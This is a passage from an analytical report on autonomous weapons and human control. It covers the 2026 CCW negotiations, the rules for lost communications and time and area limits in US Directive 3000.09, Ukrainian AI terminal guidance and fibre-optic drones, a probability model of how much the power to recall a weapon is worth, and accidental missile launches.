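- Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027.
- Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.
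- The United States preferred voluntary norms, according to the legal news site Jurist.
- Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and raised procedural objections.

Stop Killer Robots announced its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one.

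The most detailed account of the bargaining is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), published in a newsletter from Lex International, an advocacy group that wants binding rules. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority backed the plan for a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening other delegations had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate" and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases had been removed.

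The conference ended on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and only then will states decide whether it is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. That wording does not commit them to a rule that people must be able to stop an autonomous weapon after launch.

UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, said the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Three days later, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric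 argued for human control at the UN Security Council.

Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will now have to seek them outside the CCW. Governments did this in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. They got a treaty quickly, but Russia and the United States never joined it.

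## The case for limits set before launch

Some people accept a weapon that nobody can call off, as long as its users set tight enough limits on it before launch. These limits would cover the types of target it may attack, the area where it may attack them, how long it may search, and the surroundings in which forces may use it. The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, comes close to this view. The ICRC wants the same kinds of limits but also wants human supervision.

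Limits set before launch do not let people act on information that arrives later, as recall does. They help only by reducing the time and space in which the situation can change.

### How limits reduce the risk

Suppose a drone without a communication link searches a square two kilometres on each side for army trucks. A reconnaissance crew has just checked the square and found no civilians, but civilian vehicles normally drive into it at random, about two an hour. During a 30-minute search, the chance that at least one arrives is about 63%. If the drone may search for only six minutes, the chance falls to about 18%.

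A smaller area also lowers the chance that a vehicle arrives during the search. If the square measures 500 metres on each side, its boundary is a quarter as long, and a quarter as many vehicles will cross it if traffic is evenly spread. For a six-minute search, the chance is then about 5%.

The limit on target types reduces the danger further, because the drone should ignore most civilian vehicles that arrive. If its software mistakes one in 50 of them for an army truck, the chance of a wrongful attack is about 2% for the long search of the large square and 0.1% for the short search of the small one. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the limits multiply one another's effect.

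The same limits make the drone less likely to meet an army truck, so they suit attacks on targets that someone has already roughly located. How strict the limits must be depends most on the surroundings. Far out at sea, where few civilians pass, a commander can allow a larger area and a longer search, but in a town even a search of a few minutes may be too dangerous.

A time limit can also partly substitute for recall when orders change. If a truce begins just after launch, a drone with a six-minute limit can break it for at most six minutes.

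Time limits are easier to enforce than area limits because a drone needs only a clock to keep to them. To stay inside an area, it has to know its own position, and spoofing can give it a false one. A drone flying at 25 metres per second with a six-minute limit can travel no more than nine kilometres, even if its navigation fails completely. The battery also limits flight time, and faulty software cannot extend that limit. Timers can fail, however, as some in mines have.

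### The 2012 rule on lost communications

The Department of Defense issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as drones, to ensure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" the weapon did not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone whose link was jammed could finish its attack on a tank the operator had chosen, but it could not choose another itself.

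A weapon that met the rule could go through the ordinary approval process, but developers of one that did not had to get approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding.

The 2023 version omits this rule, but other provisions still do much of its work:

- A semi-autonomous weapon must still be intended to engage only what an operator has selected.
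- The 2023 text defines a "specific target group", which the 2012 text did not. Under the old wording, a developer might have argued that every tank of one model formed such a group. The new definition rules that out.
- A semi-autonomous weapon escapes senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to act as an autonomous one. A drone built to search for new targets after losing its link has such a mode, so it needs approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

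The change still matters for accidents. Suppose a drone loses its link, then loses its lock on the chosen tank and locks onto a bus. Under the 2012 text, a design that allowed this arguably broke an explicit requirement. The 2023 text defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is intended to do, and nobody intended the attack on the bus. The directive treats that attack as an "unintended engagement", which developers must make acceptably rare.

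Testing should catch some of these faults. The 2023 text requires confidence that weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and jamming is an obvious countermeasure. But testers no longer have a specific rule about lost communications to check a drone against.

The 2023 text also widened an exemption for defensive weapons. Both versions let supervised autonomous weapons defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks without senior review. The newer version specifies that this includes weapons stationed away from the base they protect, and it adds the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Operators may have to supervise such weapons over a network, which an enemy can jam. Much of the protection comes from limiting the exemption to attacks on materiel, meaning equipment such as incoming missiles and drones. The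 2012 text barred these weapons from selecting people as targets.

### Limits on time and area

The 2012 text required weapons to complete an engagement within a time "consistent with commander and operator intentions". The 2023 text also required them to stay within a geographic area and other environmental and operational constraints.

The directive requires limits, but neither version sets a maximum search time or area. Both a six-minute search of one field and a ten-hour search of a province would meet this provision, provided the commander intended those limits and the weapon keeps to them.

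Other parts of the 2023 directive give commanders and developers some reason to tighten the limits set before launch. Users must obey the law of war, and senior reviewers must verify that a weapon's design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets". Developers also need a new review if the software, mission, targets, operating environment or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved, so approval to search for warships on the open sea would probably not cover a search for trucks in a city. This review requirement is the closest the directive comes to limiting the surroundings in which a weapon may be used.

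Both versions also cover a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within its limits. The 2012 text required it to end the engagement or "seek" further input from an operator before continuing. That wording is weak when communications are jammed, because a drone can transmit a request that nobody receives. Its designer could argue that the drone had sought input and was free to continue, although this would defeat the purpose of asking.

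In 2023 the Department of Defense replaced "seek" with "obtain" in its directive. A drone that gets no answer must therefore end the engagement, and under complete jamming this is its only permitted option. The directive does not specify whether the drone should then fly home, ditch or destroy itself.

This requirement applies only when the weapon cannot finish within its limits. Within them, an autonomous weapon that has passed senior review may choose and attack targets without contacting anyone. The 2023 text defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets". It therefore does not require a weapon to abandon every attack when the link fails, although doing so would reduce the risk of hitting the wrong thing.

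However, the 2023 text also includes the department's ethical principles for AI, which call for "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Nobody can remotely disengage or deactivate a drone without a link. Onboard software could shut the weapon down if it detected a fault, but it may not detect one when the drone has mistaken a tractor for an armoured vehicle.

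Besides mines, the directive excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, such as wire-guided missiles. This exclusion matters less because a person steers the weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

### Rules still under negotiation

The review the White House ordered in June 2026 could still change any of this. Just Security has called on the Pentagon to clarify how narrow a "specific target group" must be. The Pentagon could also restore the rule on lost communications, or state what a weapon must do when its request for input goes unanswered.

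In its 2023 report, the UN expert group in Geneva agreed that states should, "when necessary", limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. Like the Pentagon, the group set no figures, and the words "when necessary" leave each government much discretion. The instrument the group is to draft in 2027 and 2028 could make such limits binding or leave them voluntary.

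### A drone test in Sweden

In a test in January 2026, people and software shared the work of choosing a target. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a small BAE Systems ALMA drone flying over a snow-covered test range in Sweden. Running software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems, the drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive charge. People set the mission and its parameters and pressed the button to start it. They also kept a pilot on standby, but the pilot did not intervene. The drone also relied on a human-drawn map, according to Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026).

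Press reports disagree about whether the drone had a communication link during the exercise. Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, describes "zero external comms", while InternetUA reports a continuous connection throughout. Both could be right if the link was working but the software did not need it. In that case the pilot could probably have stopped the attack, and the test did not show that limits set before launch can replace recall.

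*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by the developer, Scaleout, explains more about how the software chooses a target. It names a different drone and different targets (a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle), so it may describe another flight from the same series of demonstrations. The software scores each detected object using criteria that people can set for the mission, and the drone pursues the one with the highest score. The drone can switch targets if a higher-scoring object comes into view. If it loses sight of its target, it flies to the last known position and looks again.

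The people in charge therefore choose the priorities but not the particular vehicle. They might know that the drone ranks radars above trucks without knowing which radar it will find, or whether it will find one. Under the US definitions, a drone used this way would be an autonomous weapon, because a type of vehicle is not a specific target group.

Controlled surroundings probably did more than the software to keep the Swedish test safe, because organisers can keep bystanders off a test range and choose which vehicles are on it. To test the limits, they would need to park a civilian tractor inside the permitted area and an army vehicle just outside it, then check that the drone attacked neither. Scaleout doesn't mention such a trial, or any boundary at which a drone pursuing a moving target must turn back.

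Software updates can alter a limit without anyone rewriting it. Scaleout plans to train its detection models on data that military units gather in the field and to send updated models to drones without manual intervention. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* reports that the company is also working with another firm, AI Verse, to train models on synthetic data. After an update, a commander's order may still read "armoured vehicles" while the software accepts a somewhat different set of objects as matches. The US directive requires appropriate testing of such changes made after a weapon's initial operational trials.

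Ukrainian forces have used a looser version of this method in combat. According to The Decoder, an operator using software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer marks an area and authorises an attack, and the drones decide among themselves which will strike and when. In a typical mission, a reconnaissance drone first maps a route to a Russian position, so people know roughly what is there. But because the drones choose when to strike, the operator does not know exactly when the area needs to be free of civilians.

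*Line Crossed?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian manufacturer sent ten quadcopters towards the front line near Bakhmut in a test, with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that they killed two Russian soldiers. It also notes that Kyiv has not officially confirmed the test. With almost no limit set on targets, bystanders' safety depended almost entirely on their being out of the drones' path. A medic or a soldier trying to surrender would have been as much a target as anyone else.

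### Who will be in the area

Even tight limits on where, when and what a weapon may strike do not determine who will be there when it does. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia was trying to reach a petrol station. It could have stayed within limits on target type, area and time and still killed them.

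The calculation for the drone searching for army trucks was based on civilian vehicles arriving at their usual rate, which may not hold in a war. If shelling starts in the next village, 30 cars might flee along the same road in ten minutes. If that road crosses the 500-metre square, about 18 of them would enter it during a six-minute search. With the same error rate of one in 50, the chance that the software mistakes at least one for an army truck is about 30%, instead of 0.1%. An operator with a working link could see the cars and call the drone off.

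Planners usually estimate traffic from what they have seen before. An evacuation makes those estimates useless just when a mistake would do the most harm. A wide safety margin helps, but nobody can calculate how wide it must be without knowing how unusual the traffic will be.

Supporters can reply that planners should count time from the last observation, not from the start of the search. In Just Security's example of the scattered tanks, reconnaissance spotted the formation 20 minutes before the brigade launched its drones. If the flight then takes ten minutes and the search six, the information is 36 minutes old when the search ends, and a tank moving at ten metres per second could have travelled more than 21 kilometres. A rule that the drones must strike within six minutes of the last sighting would have prevented this launch. It would also rule out many long-range attacks, unless someone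 else could watch the target and send the drones updates, which would require a link.

Just Security argues that hunting the tanks one by one, even inside the planned area, could break the connection between the commander's original judgement and the eventual strike. If the drones then violated the law of war, it is unclear whether or how the commander who approved the attack would be responsible.

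Limits are more convincing where the people present are unlikely to change, or will change predictably, such as in closed airspace or a sea lane that merchant ships have left. They are least convincing when the targets are people, because a soldier can surrender without leaving the area and in far less time than any useful time limit.

Limits also make drones less effective. An enemy who works out a drone's search time can keep vehicles under cover until it ends, and one who learns the boundary can park outside it. If drones keep coming back or running out of battery without finding anything, commanders will want larger areas, longer searches and broader target lists. The effects of these changes multiply, even if each change seems small. Doubling the search time, the rate at which civilian vehicles enter the area and the software's error rate would together make a wrongful attack about eight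 times as likely.

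## Fibre-optic drones and onboard guidance as answers to jamming

Two technologies now common in Ukraine weaken the assumption that jamming forces a choice between losing the weapon and losing control of it. Most arguments about weapons without links make this assumption. Terminal guidance lets a drone finish an attack its operator has begun, which can cut the time out of contact to seconds. A fibre-optic cable carries commands and video where jammers cannot reach them, so the operator can stay in control until impact.

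### How terminal guidance works

The operator flies the drone by radio until the target appears on the screen, then marks it. CSIS saw a demonstration of a module made by The Fourth Law that works this way. When the pilot flipped a switch, a red square appeared around a moving truck and software took over the flying. One algorithm tracked the truck from one camera image to the next, and another steered the drone towards it. The tracking and steering don't need the radio, so the drone continues towards the target if the link drops. The module costs about $50 to $100.

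If the link still works, the pilot may keep some control. With the VGI-9, another widely used Ukrainian system, pilots can make small corrections during the dive. CSIS calls a drone with this system semi-autonomous, which fits the US definition.

Terminal guidance helps most against small jammers that protect a few hundred metres around a vehicle or trench, because a drone that locks on from outside that area can cross it without a link to its operator. Estimates of the lock-on distance vary. CSIS gives an average of one kilometre in combat and up to two in the best conditions, but a Ukrainian manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away. A newer module, the TFL-1, takes over for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to a Le Monde report summarised in Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones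 battlefield boost*. At 25 metres per second, a drone that locks on from two kilometres away takes 80 seconds to reach its target.

### Losing the target or switching to another

The simplest trackers follow a patch of the picture without identifying what it shows. If the truck turns, drives behind trees or disappears into smoke, the patch changes and the software may lose track of the truck. It may also lock onto a similar-looking object nearby, as the Lancet that hit a pile of debris apparently did. Fog, darkness and camouflage make both errors more likely. The manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War also said drones had trouble homing on moving targets, although drone makers told CSIS that the VGI-9 can hit vehicles travelling at 80 kilometres per hour.

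Newer software also recognises types of object. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex says that his system was trained on motorcycles, cars and other objects, and that it moves his mark onto the vehicle. This helps a pilot who has a poor picture or a shaky hand, but the software could also move the mark from a camouflaged gun to a civilian car parked beside it. If the link is working, the pilot might notice and correct the error, but after the link drops, the drone will attack the car.

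If a drone loses its target and flies on to the last known position, it behaves much like a shell. If it looks for another object of the same type, it has started to choose targets itself, even though a person chose the first one.

### Hit rates with and without guidance

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. It interviewed some manufacturers that sell these systems, and it does not describe a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without autonomous navigation.

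The improvement also depends on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told CSIS that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50% of the time without guidance. If guidance raised that to 70–80%, they would hit about 1.4 to 2.7 times as often. An average crew reaching the same rate would hit 3.5 to 8 times as often.

Later reports give similar success rates. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, summarises an 18-month New York Times investigation that found hit rates above 70% for autonomous drones from a venture founded by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* reports that one of these drones, the Bumblebee, can hit its target through heavy jamming even after losing contact with its pilot. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* cites a Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones and credits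 the Hornet, a larger model from the same venture, with a success rate above 80%. The channel has no reason to advertise a Ukrainian weapon, but it may want to alarm Russian commanders into acting.

These rates may leave out the drones that never got close enough to lock on. The manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War said that in 2025 Ukrainian crews struggled to get quadcopters with machine vision within range of a target. If jamming stops half the drones before lock-on and 80% of the rest hit, only 40% of those launched hit their targets. A hit may also do little damage, because the software aims at a tank and not at a weak point on it. This may be why some Ukrainian pilots avoid automatic lock-on while they still have video.

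Use of terminal guidance has grown quickly. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that neither side was using such drones at scale. By November 2025 Ukraine had dozens of guidance systems, some of them in thousands of drones, according to Pavlov and Hunder. In January 2026 DroneXL counted over 80,000 guided weapons, including more than 50,000 Underdog modules and 30,000 X-Drone systems. That is still few compared with the 4.5 million FPV drones that Molloy says Ukraine produced in 2025.

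In 2026 onboard guidance spread to longer-range drones. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates this to the spring, when fixed-wing drones with AI targeting began attacking Russian supply convoys up to about 240 kilometres behind the front. A defence source told Rozouvan (2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*) that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to early September, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. Russia has similar technology. On 2 December it struck Kyiv with drones that use an autonomous guidance system, according to Kryzhanivska (2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*).

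### How a fibre-optic drone keeps its link

A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of glass fibre about as thick as a human hair. The fibre unwinds as the drone flies, so it lies still behind the drone instead of dragging. A converter on board turns the camera's signal into light, which travels through the fibre to the operator, and the operator's commands travel back through the same fibre.

Radio jamming does not affect signals sent as light through a glass fibre. Hills and walls that would block a radio signal don't affect them either, as long as the cable holds. A radio-controlled drone often loses its picture as it descends towards the target, but a fibre-optic drone keeps a clear one until it hits. The operator can see a child step into the road and steer away if there is still time. The U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* says the clearer picture also helps operators recognise inflatable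 decoy vehicles.

One interviewee told Molloy that fibre-optic drones can fly along hallways and down stairs into basements, where a radio drone would lose its signal. Crews also land them near a road to wait for a vehicle. The cable lets a person watch the road throughout and choose what to attack, whereas a drone waiting without a link must select its own target.

Fibre-optic guidance spread fast because it was simple. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist, documented a Russian fibre-optic FPV drone in March 2024, and Ukraine soon copied it. In *Mapping the MilTech War*, Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) even say that fibre-optic drones made the electronic-warfare race between the two countries obsolete.

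### Range, weight and broken cables

Cables have become much longer. In May 2025 Yas, who commands the drone battalion of Ukraine's Azov brigade, said in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s Fiber-Optic Drone War* that his unit had used fibre-optic drones at up to 15 kilometres and that Russia had reached 30. Molloy puts the typical range on both sides at 15 to 25 kilometres by January 2026, and cites later reports of 40 to 50 kilometres and of Russian efforts to reach 65. RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) also mentions cables of up to 50 kilometres, and notes that the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah is adopting the weapon.

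A Chinese company now sells 100-kilometre reels of optical fibre for drones in Russia, according to *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026). Their availability does not prove that a drone can carry one that far and arrive with the cable intact.

The spool weighs more than a kilogram, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), and that weight reduces the explosives or batteries a drone can carry. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026) reports that Russia has recently put fibre-optic cables on its fixed-wing Molniya drones as well. Fixed-wing aircraft can generally lift more and fly further than quadcopters.

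A cable also slows the drone down where it might snag. In the wooded parts of Russia's Kursk region, Russian fibre-optic drones had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. Even in the open, a drone flying at 60 kilometres per hour, a speed one of Molloy's interviewees mentioned, needs 20 minutes to cover 20 kilometres.

There is no reliable public figure for how often cables break. Yas estimated that a fully working fibre-optic drone has about a 50% chance of striking its target, while a radio drone's chance of even reaching the target can fall to 30%. The cable presumably causes some of the fibre-optic drones' failures. Yas said that pilots' mistakes can tear it, and TWZ shows a Russian drone cutting a Ukrainian drone's cable with its rotors.

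Bad spools cause failures too. Alexey Babenko, a Ukrainian manufacturer whose comments TWZ reproduces, said in April 2025 that Ukrainian drones with longer spools succeeded only 30% of the time at 15 kilometres, against 80% for Russian flights of up to 20 kilometres. The gap may come from how the spools are made. According to Ukrainska Pravda, Russia orders ready-wound spools from China, while most Ukrainian firms wind theirs on homemade machines, and a momentary power cut can spoil a whole batch.

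After a flight, the cable lies on the ground between the launch site and the target, so an enemy can in principle follow it back to the crew. This is harder where hundreds of cables cross the same field. One of Molloy's interviewees said there were so many cables around Pokrovsk that they wrapped around the wheels and tracks of vehicles and stopped them.

### How many drones use fibre, and who makes it

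Estimates of how common fibre-optic drones are differ widely, mostly because they describe different units and dates:

- Fewer than 5% of the Azov battalion's drones used fibre in May 2025, according to Yas.
- A Ukrainian military analyst, Serhii Melnyk, told Ukrainska Pravda in January 2026 that the share was no more than 15% along the whole front.
- Ukraine's National Guard had reached 70% by September 2026, as Vivdych reported.
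- A Ukrainian drone operator told Gwara Media (2026) that 90% of the drones Russia used to attack his combat area in the Kharkiv region were fibre-optic.

Melnyk's figure may be too low. Ukraine's outgoing defence minister said in January that the armed forces had received 352,000 fibre-optic drones since July 2025, or nearly 60,000 a month. Molloy puts Ukraine's total drone use in 2025 at more than 200,000 a month, so fibre-optic drones would have made up roughly a quarter if crews had used them all. But some were defective, and others may still have been in storage.

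Price now limits the use of fibre more than jamming does. The price of drone fibre rose from about $4 per kilometre to $30 during 2026, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Russian state outlet Vesti. In May, Ukrainian soldier Dimko Zhluktenko wrote that the price of a 50-kilometre spool had risen from $300 to $2,500 and that troops were using fibre less, according to 404 Media (2026). The National Guard's figure suggests that not every force cut back.

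The Financial Times forecasts that drone makers' demand for optical fibre will reach 146 million kilometres by the end of 2026, 155% more than a year earlier. That implies demand of about 57 million kilometres in 2025, which is consistent with the Ukranews (2026) estimate of 50 to 60 million for Ukraine and Russia together. If each drone carries 20 kilometres of fibre, 146 million kilometres would supply about seven million drones. AI data centres compete for the same fibre.

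China makes more than 60% of the world's optical fibre, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Faces Fiber Optic Price Surge from China*. Russia's plant is closed. Ukraine assembles spools but does not make the fibre, so it must pay the world price, according to another DroneXL (2026) article. China already bans the sale of some key drone components to Ukraine, so a Ukrainian army that relied on fibre to keep control of its weapons would depend partly on the Chinese government's decisions.

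### Other ways of keeping a link

A radio link can survive jamming if it is hard to find or hard to drown out. With frequency hopping, the drone and its operator switch channels many times a second in a prearranged order. Without that order, a jammer has to spread its power over all the channels, so if there are 100, each gets a hundredth of the power. A jammer that is as powerful as the operator's transmitter but ten times closer to the drone would then be about as strong as the operator's signal in any one channel, instead of a hundred times stronger.

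Video is harder to protect this way because it takes up far more of the spectrum than steering commands. Jamming operators also adapt. Yas said that when his unit changed frequencies, the Russians learned to jam the new ones and quickly shared the method across their forces. The drones also crowd the spectrum, so units have to agree on who uses which frequency.

A relay drone shortens the distance the signal has to travel and can carry it over hills. Yas's crews sometimes landed a relay on the roof of a building before sending another drone inside, and the picture was very good. But a relay needs its own link, which can also fail, and somebody has to fly it.

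Better radios can hold a connection over long distances. CSIS, drawing on talks with the manufacturer, describes a 2024 Ukrainian test in which Shield AI's V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft kept working on a range with seven powerful jammers. It then took off about 40 kilometres behind the front, flew another 95 kilometres into contested territory, found a Russian air-defence battery and sent back its coordinates. An expensive radio makes more sense for the V-BAT, which is reusable, than for a single-use attack drone.

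Some drones use a civilian network instead. Molloy describes models that carry Ukrainian SIM cards and receive commands over mobile internet. They need coverage near the target, and the defender may be able to switch the network off. A Starlink satellite terminal now costs less than a reel of fibre, according to Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones*. A terminal could let an operator fly a drone from hundreds of kilometres away. Kostiuk and colleagues warn that satellite links are vulnerable to electronic attack and depend on a single company, which could block service in a particular area.

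### Comparing the options

The cost per hit is the drone's price divided by its success rate. Suppose a radio-controlled FPV drone costs $500. At the 10–20% success rate CSIS gives, each hit costs $2,500 to $5,000. Adding a $100 guidance module raises the price to $600, but at a 70–80% success rate each hit costs about $750 to $860. If jamming stopped half of the guided drones before lock-on, their cost per hit would double to about $1,500 to $1,700.

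Yas put the price of a fibre-optic drone with a range of ten kilometres at about $1,200. If fibre cost $30 per kilometre instead of $4, the same drone would cost about $1,460, or $2,900 per hit at his 50% success rate. With 20 kilometres of fibre at the higher price, each hit would cost about $3,500. These figures exclude the cost of crews and vehicles and do not account for hits that fail to destroy the target.

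| Option | Resistance to jamming | Range | Cost per hit | Operator workload | Can the operator stop it in the last seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary radio link | Low | 5–8 km past the front for state-supplied Ukrainian drones in 2025 | $2,500–5,000 | Constant steering | Only if the signal survives the descent |
| Radio link with terminal guidance | Low before lock-on, high after | As for ordinary radio on FPVs; over 200 km for the Hornet | $750–1,700 for an FPV | Steering until lock-on | Only if the link still works |
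| Fibre-optic cable | Complete while the cable holds | Typically 15–25 km; 40–50 km reported | $2,900–3,500 for 10–20 km | Constant steering, with care for the cable | Yes, until the last second or two |
| Relays and frequency hopping | Moderate | Depends on the relay and the radio | No reliable figure | Constant steering, plus a relay to manage | Yes, while the link holds |
| Satellite link | Varies with the enemy's equipment | Wherever the provider allows service | No reliable figure | Constant steering, possibly from far away | Yes, allowing for a short delay |

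On these numbers, terminal guidance is the cheapest way to hit a target under jamming, but it is also the option most likely to leave the operator without control in the last seconds. Rising fibre prices increase its cost advantage. An army short of money may therefore choose it even where a cable would have worked.

### Where a link can be kept

An army with enough good fibre can usually keep a person in control of a drone until impact, up to about 25 kilometres from the launch site. The main exception is dense forest, where the cable snags. Because crews launch from behind their own lines, a crew ten kilometres back with a 25-kilometre cable can strike only 15 kilometres past the front. Where fibre is unavailable, a drone with terminal guidance is out of contact for perhaps the last 20 to 80 seconds, as it flies towards a target that a person has picked.

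Between 25 and 50 kilometres, a cable is possible but expensive. At the price Zhluktenko gave, the spools alone would cost $5,000 per hit if half the drones succeeded. That may be worth paying to destroy an air-defence system, but probably not to destroy a van.

Past 50 kilometres, jamming does force a choice between losing the weapon and losing control of it. Cables are still largely unproven at that range, and a cheap drone needs a satellite, a chain of relays or an unusually good radio to stay in contact. Russia moves supplies and prepares assaults in a zone that Modern Ghana places between 30 and 120 kilometres from the front, so much of it lies at these distances. Terminal guidance can't fill the gap by itself because the camera has to see the target first. If the link fails 50 kilometres from a moving convoy, the drone has nothing to lock onto. It can turn back, fly to a point on the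 map that the convoy may have left, or search for trucks on its own.

A refinery or an airfield does not move, so a drone can reach it using stored coordinates, but nobody can then call off the attack. Some operators do stay in contact, even at very long range. CSIS reports that pilots steer Ukraine's Lyutyi drone mainly by hand on its final approach to targets more than 1,250 kilometres away. Ukrainian officials declined to explain how they maintain the connection. A Russian security source quoted by Rozouvan said that most Ukrainian drones fly pre-programmed routes, but that some sent against high-value targets remain under active control. If that is right, Ukraine can keep a link deep inside Russia and reserves it for targets that justify the expense.

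## How much the power to recall is worth

Recall can prevent a wrongful strike only if something changes, or someone discovers a mistake, while the weapon is still in the air. Most flights probably end before either happens. The value of a working link therefore depends largely on how often a recall would change the outcome.

### A simple model

Suppose that events that would make a commander call off an attack, such as a family arriving or a truce beginning, occur at random at a steady average rate r. The chance of at least one such event during a time t is then 1 − e^(−rt). If they average one every ten hours, the chance is about 0.06% for a weapon out of contact for 20 seconds, 7% for 42 minutes and 45% for six hours.

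The rate of one change every ten hours is invented for illustration. The table shows how much the answer depends on it.

| Average time between changes | 20 seconds out of contact | 42 minutes | Six hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.6% | 50% | 99.8% |
| 10 hours | 0.06% | 7% | 45% |
| 100 hours | 0.006% | 0.7% | 6% |

The comparison between flights is more reliable than any single figure. At all three rates, a change is roughly 90 to 125 times as likely during the 42-minute flight as during the 20-second one.

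A steady rate of change is also an assumption. A truce is more likely during a week of negotiations, and attacks cause changes too, such as when families flee shelling by car. The second drone in a raid may therefore face a much higher rate of change than the first.

When something changes during a flight, recall helps only if somebody notices and the order arrives in time. If observers notice half the changes and four in five of their orders arrive in time, recall prevents a wrongful strike on about 2.7% of the 42-minute flights and 0.02% of the 20-second ones. The figure for the short flights may be too high, because if an observer needs a minute to report a change and get an order sent, recall can help on a 20-second flight only when the operator sees the change through the drone's own camera.

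The model leaves out mistakes made before launch. If a commander has misidentified a car, the attack is wrong from the start, and a longer flight gives people more time to discover the error. Accidental launches are the clearest case, because the crew usually knows at once that something has gone wrong.

### Launches that nobody could undo

On 6 September 1982 the Danish frigate Peder Skram accidentally fired a live Harpoon anti-ship missile while a navy expert was testing the launch system. Balsved's *Missile Incident at Lumsaas* describes how officers ran to the foredeck to look for casualties and then could only wait. The missile passed several merchant ships, including a fully loaded car ferry, and cut some power lines. Four minutes after launch, it exploded among holiday cottages 34 kilometres away, destroying four and damaging about 130. It injured nobody, although a retired couple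 were at home about 100 metres from the explosion.

According to the manuals, no launch was possible without a special key, which was in the captain's safe at the time. An American destroyer, USS Coontz, had accidentally fired a Harpoon during a similar test the year before, but the Danish navy did not know about it. Such failures of trusted safeguards are part of the case for being able to stop a missile after launch.

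The Taiwanese navy had a deadlier accident on 1 July 2016, when a corvette at Kaohsiung fired a Hsiung Feng III supersonic anti-ship missile. Chen's *MND explains cause of missile incident* reports that a petty officer had connected four missiles to the launch system instead of two. His supervisor then left him alone to rehearse for an exercise, and he hit the launch button. The missile flew about 75 kilometres and tore through a fishing boat, killing the captain and injuring three of the crew.

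The Hsiung Feng III can carry a self-destruct system, but the crew could not use it. According to the defence ministry, the navy installs the system only for formal exercises, and this was not one (Taipei Times, *Ministry seeks to debunk missile launch conspiracies*, 2016). Bystanders therefore did not have this protection when the navy fired a missile by mistake.

On 9 March 2022 the Indian Air Force accidentally launched a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, which came down near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. Pakistani radar tracked it for six minutes and 46 seconds, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022). Pakistani officials said the missile was unarmed and damaged civilian property but hurt nobody. Several airliners were flying close to its path.

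Sources disagree about whether anyone could have stopped it:

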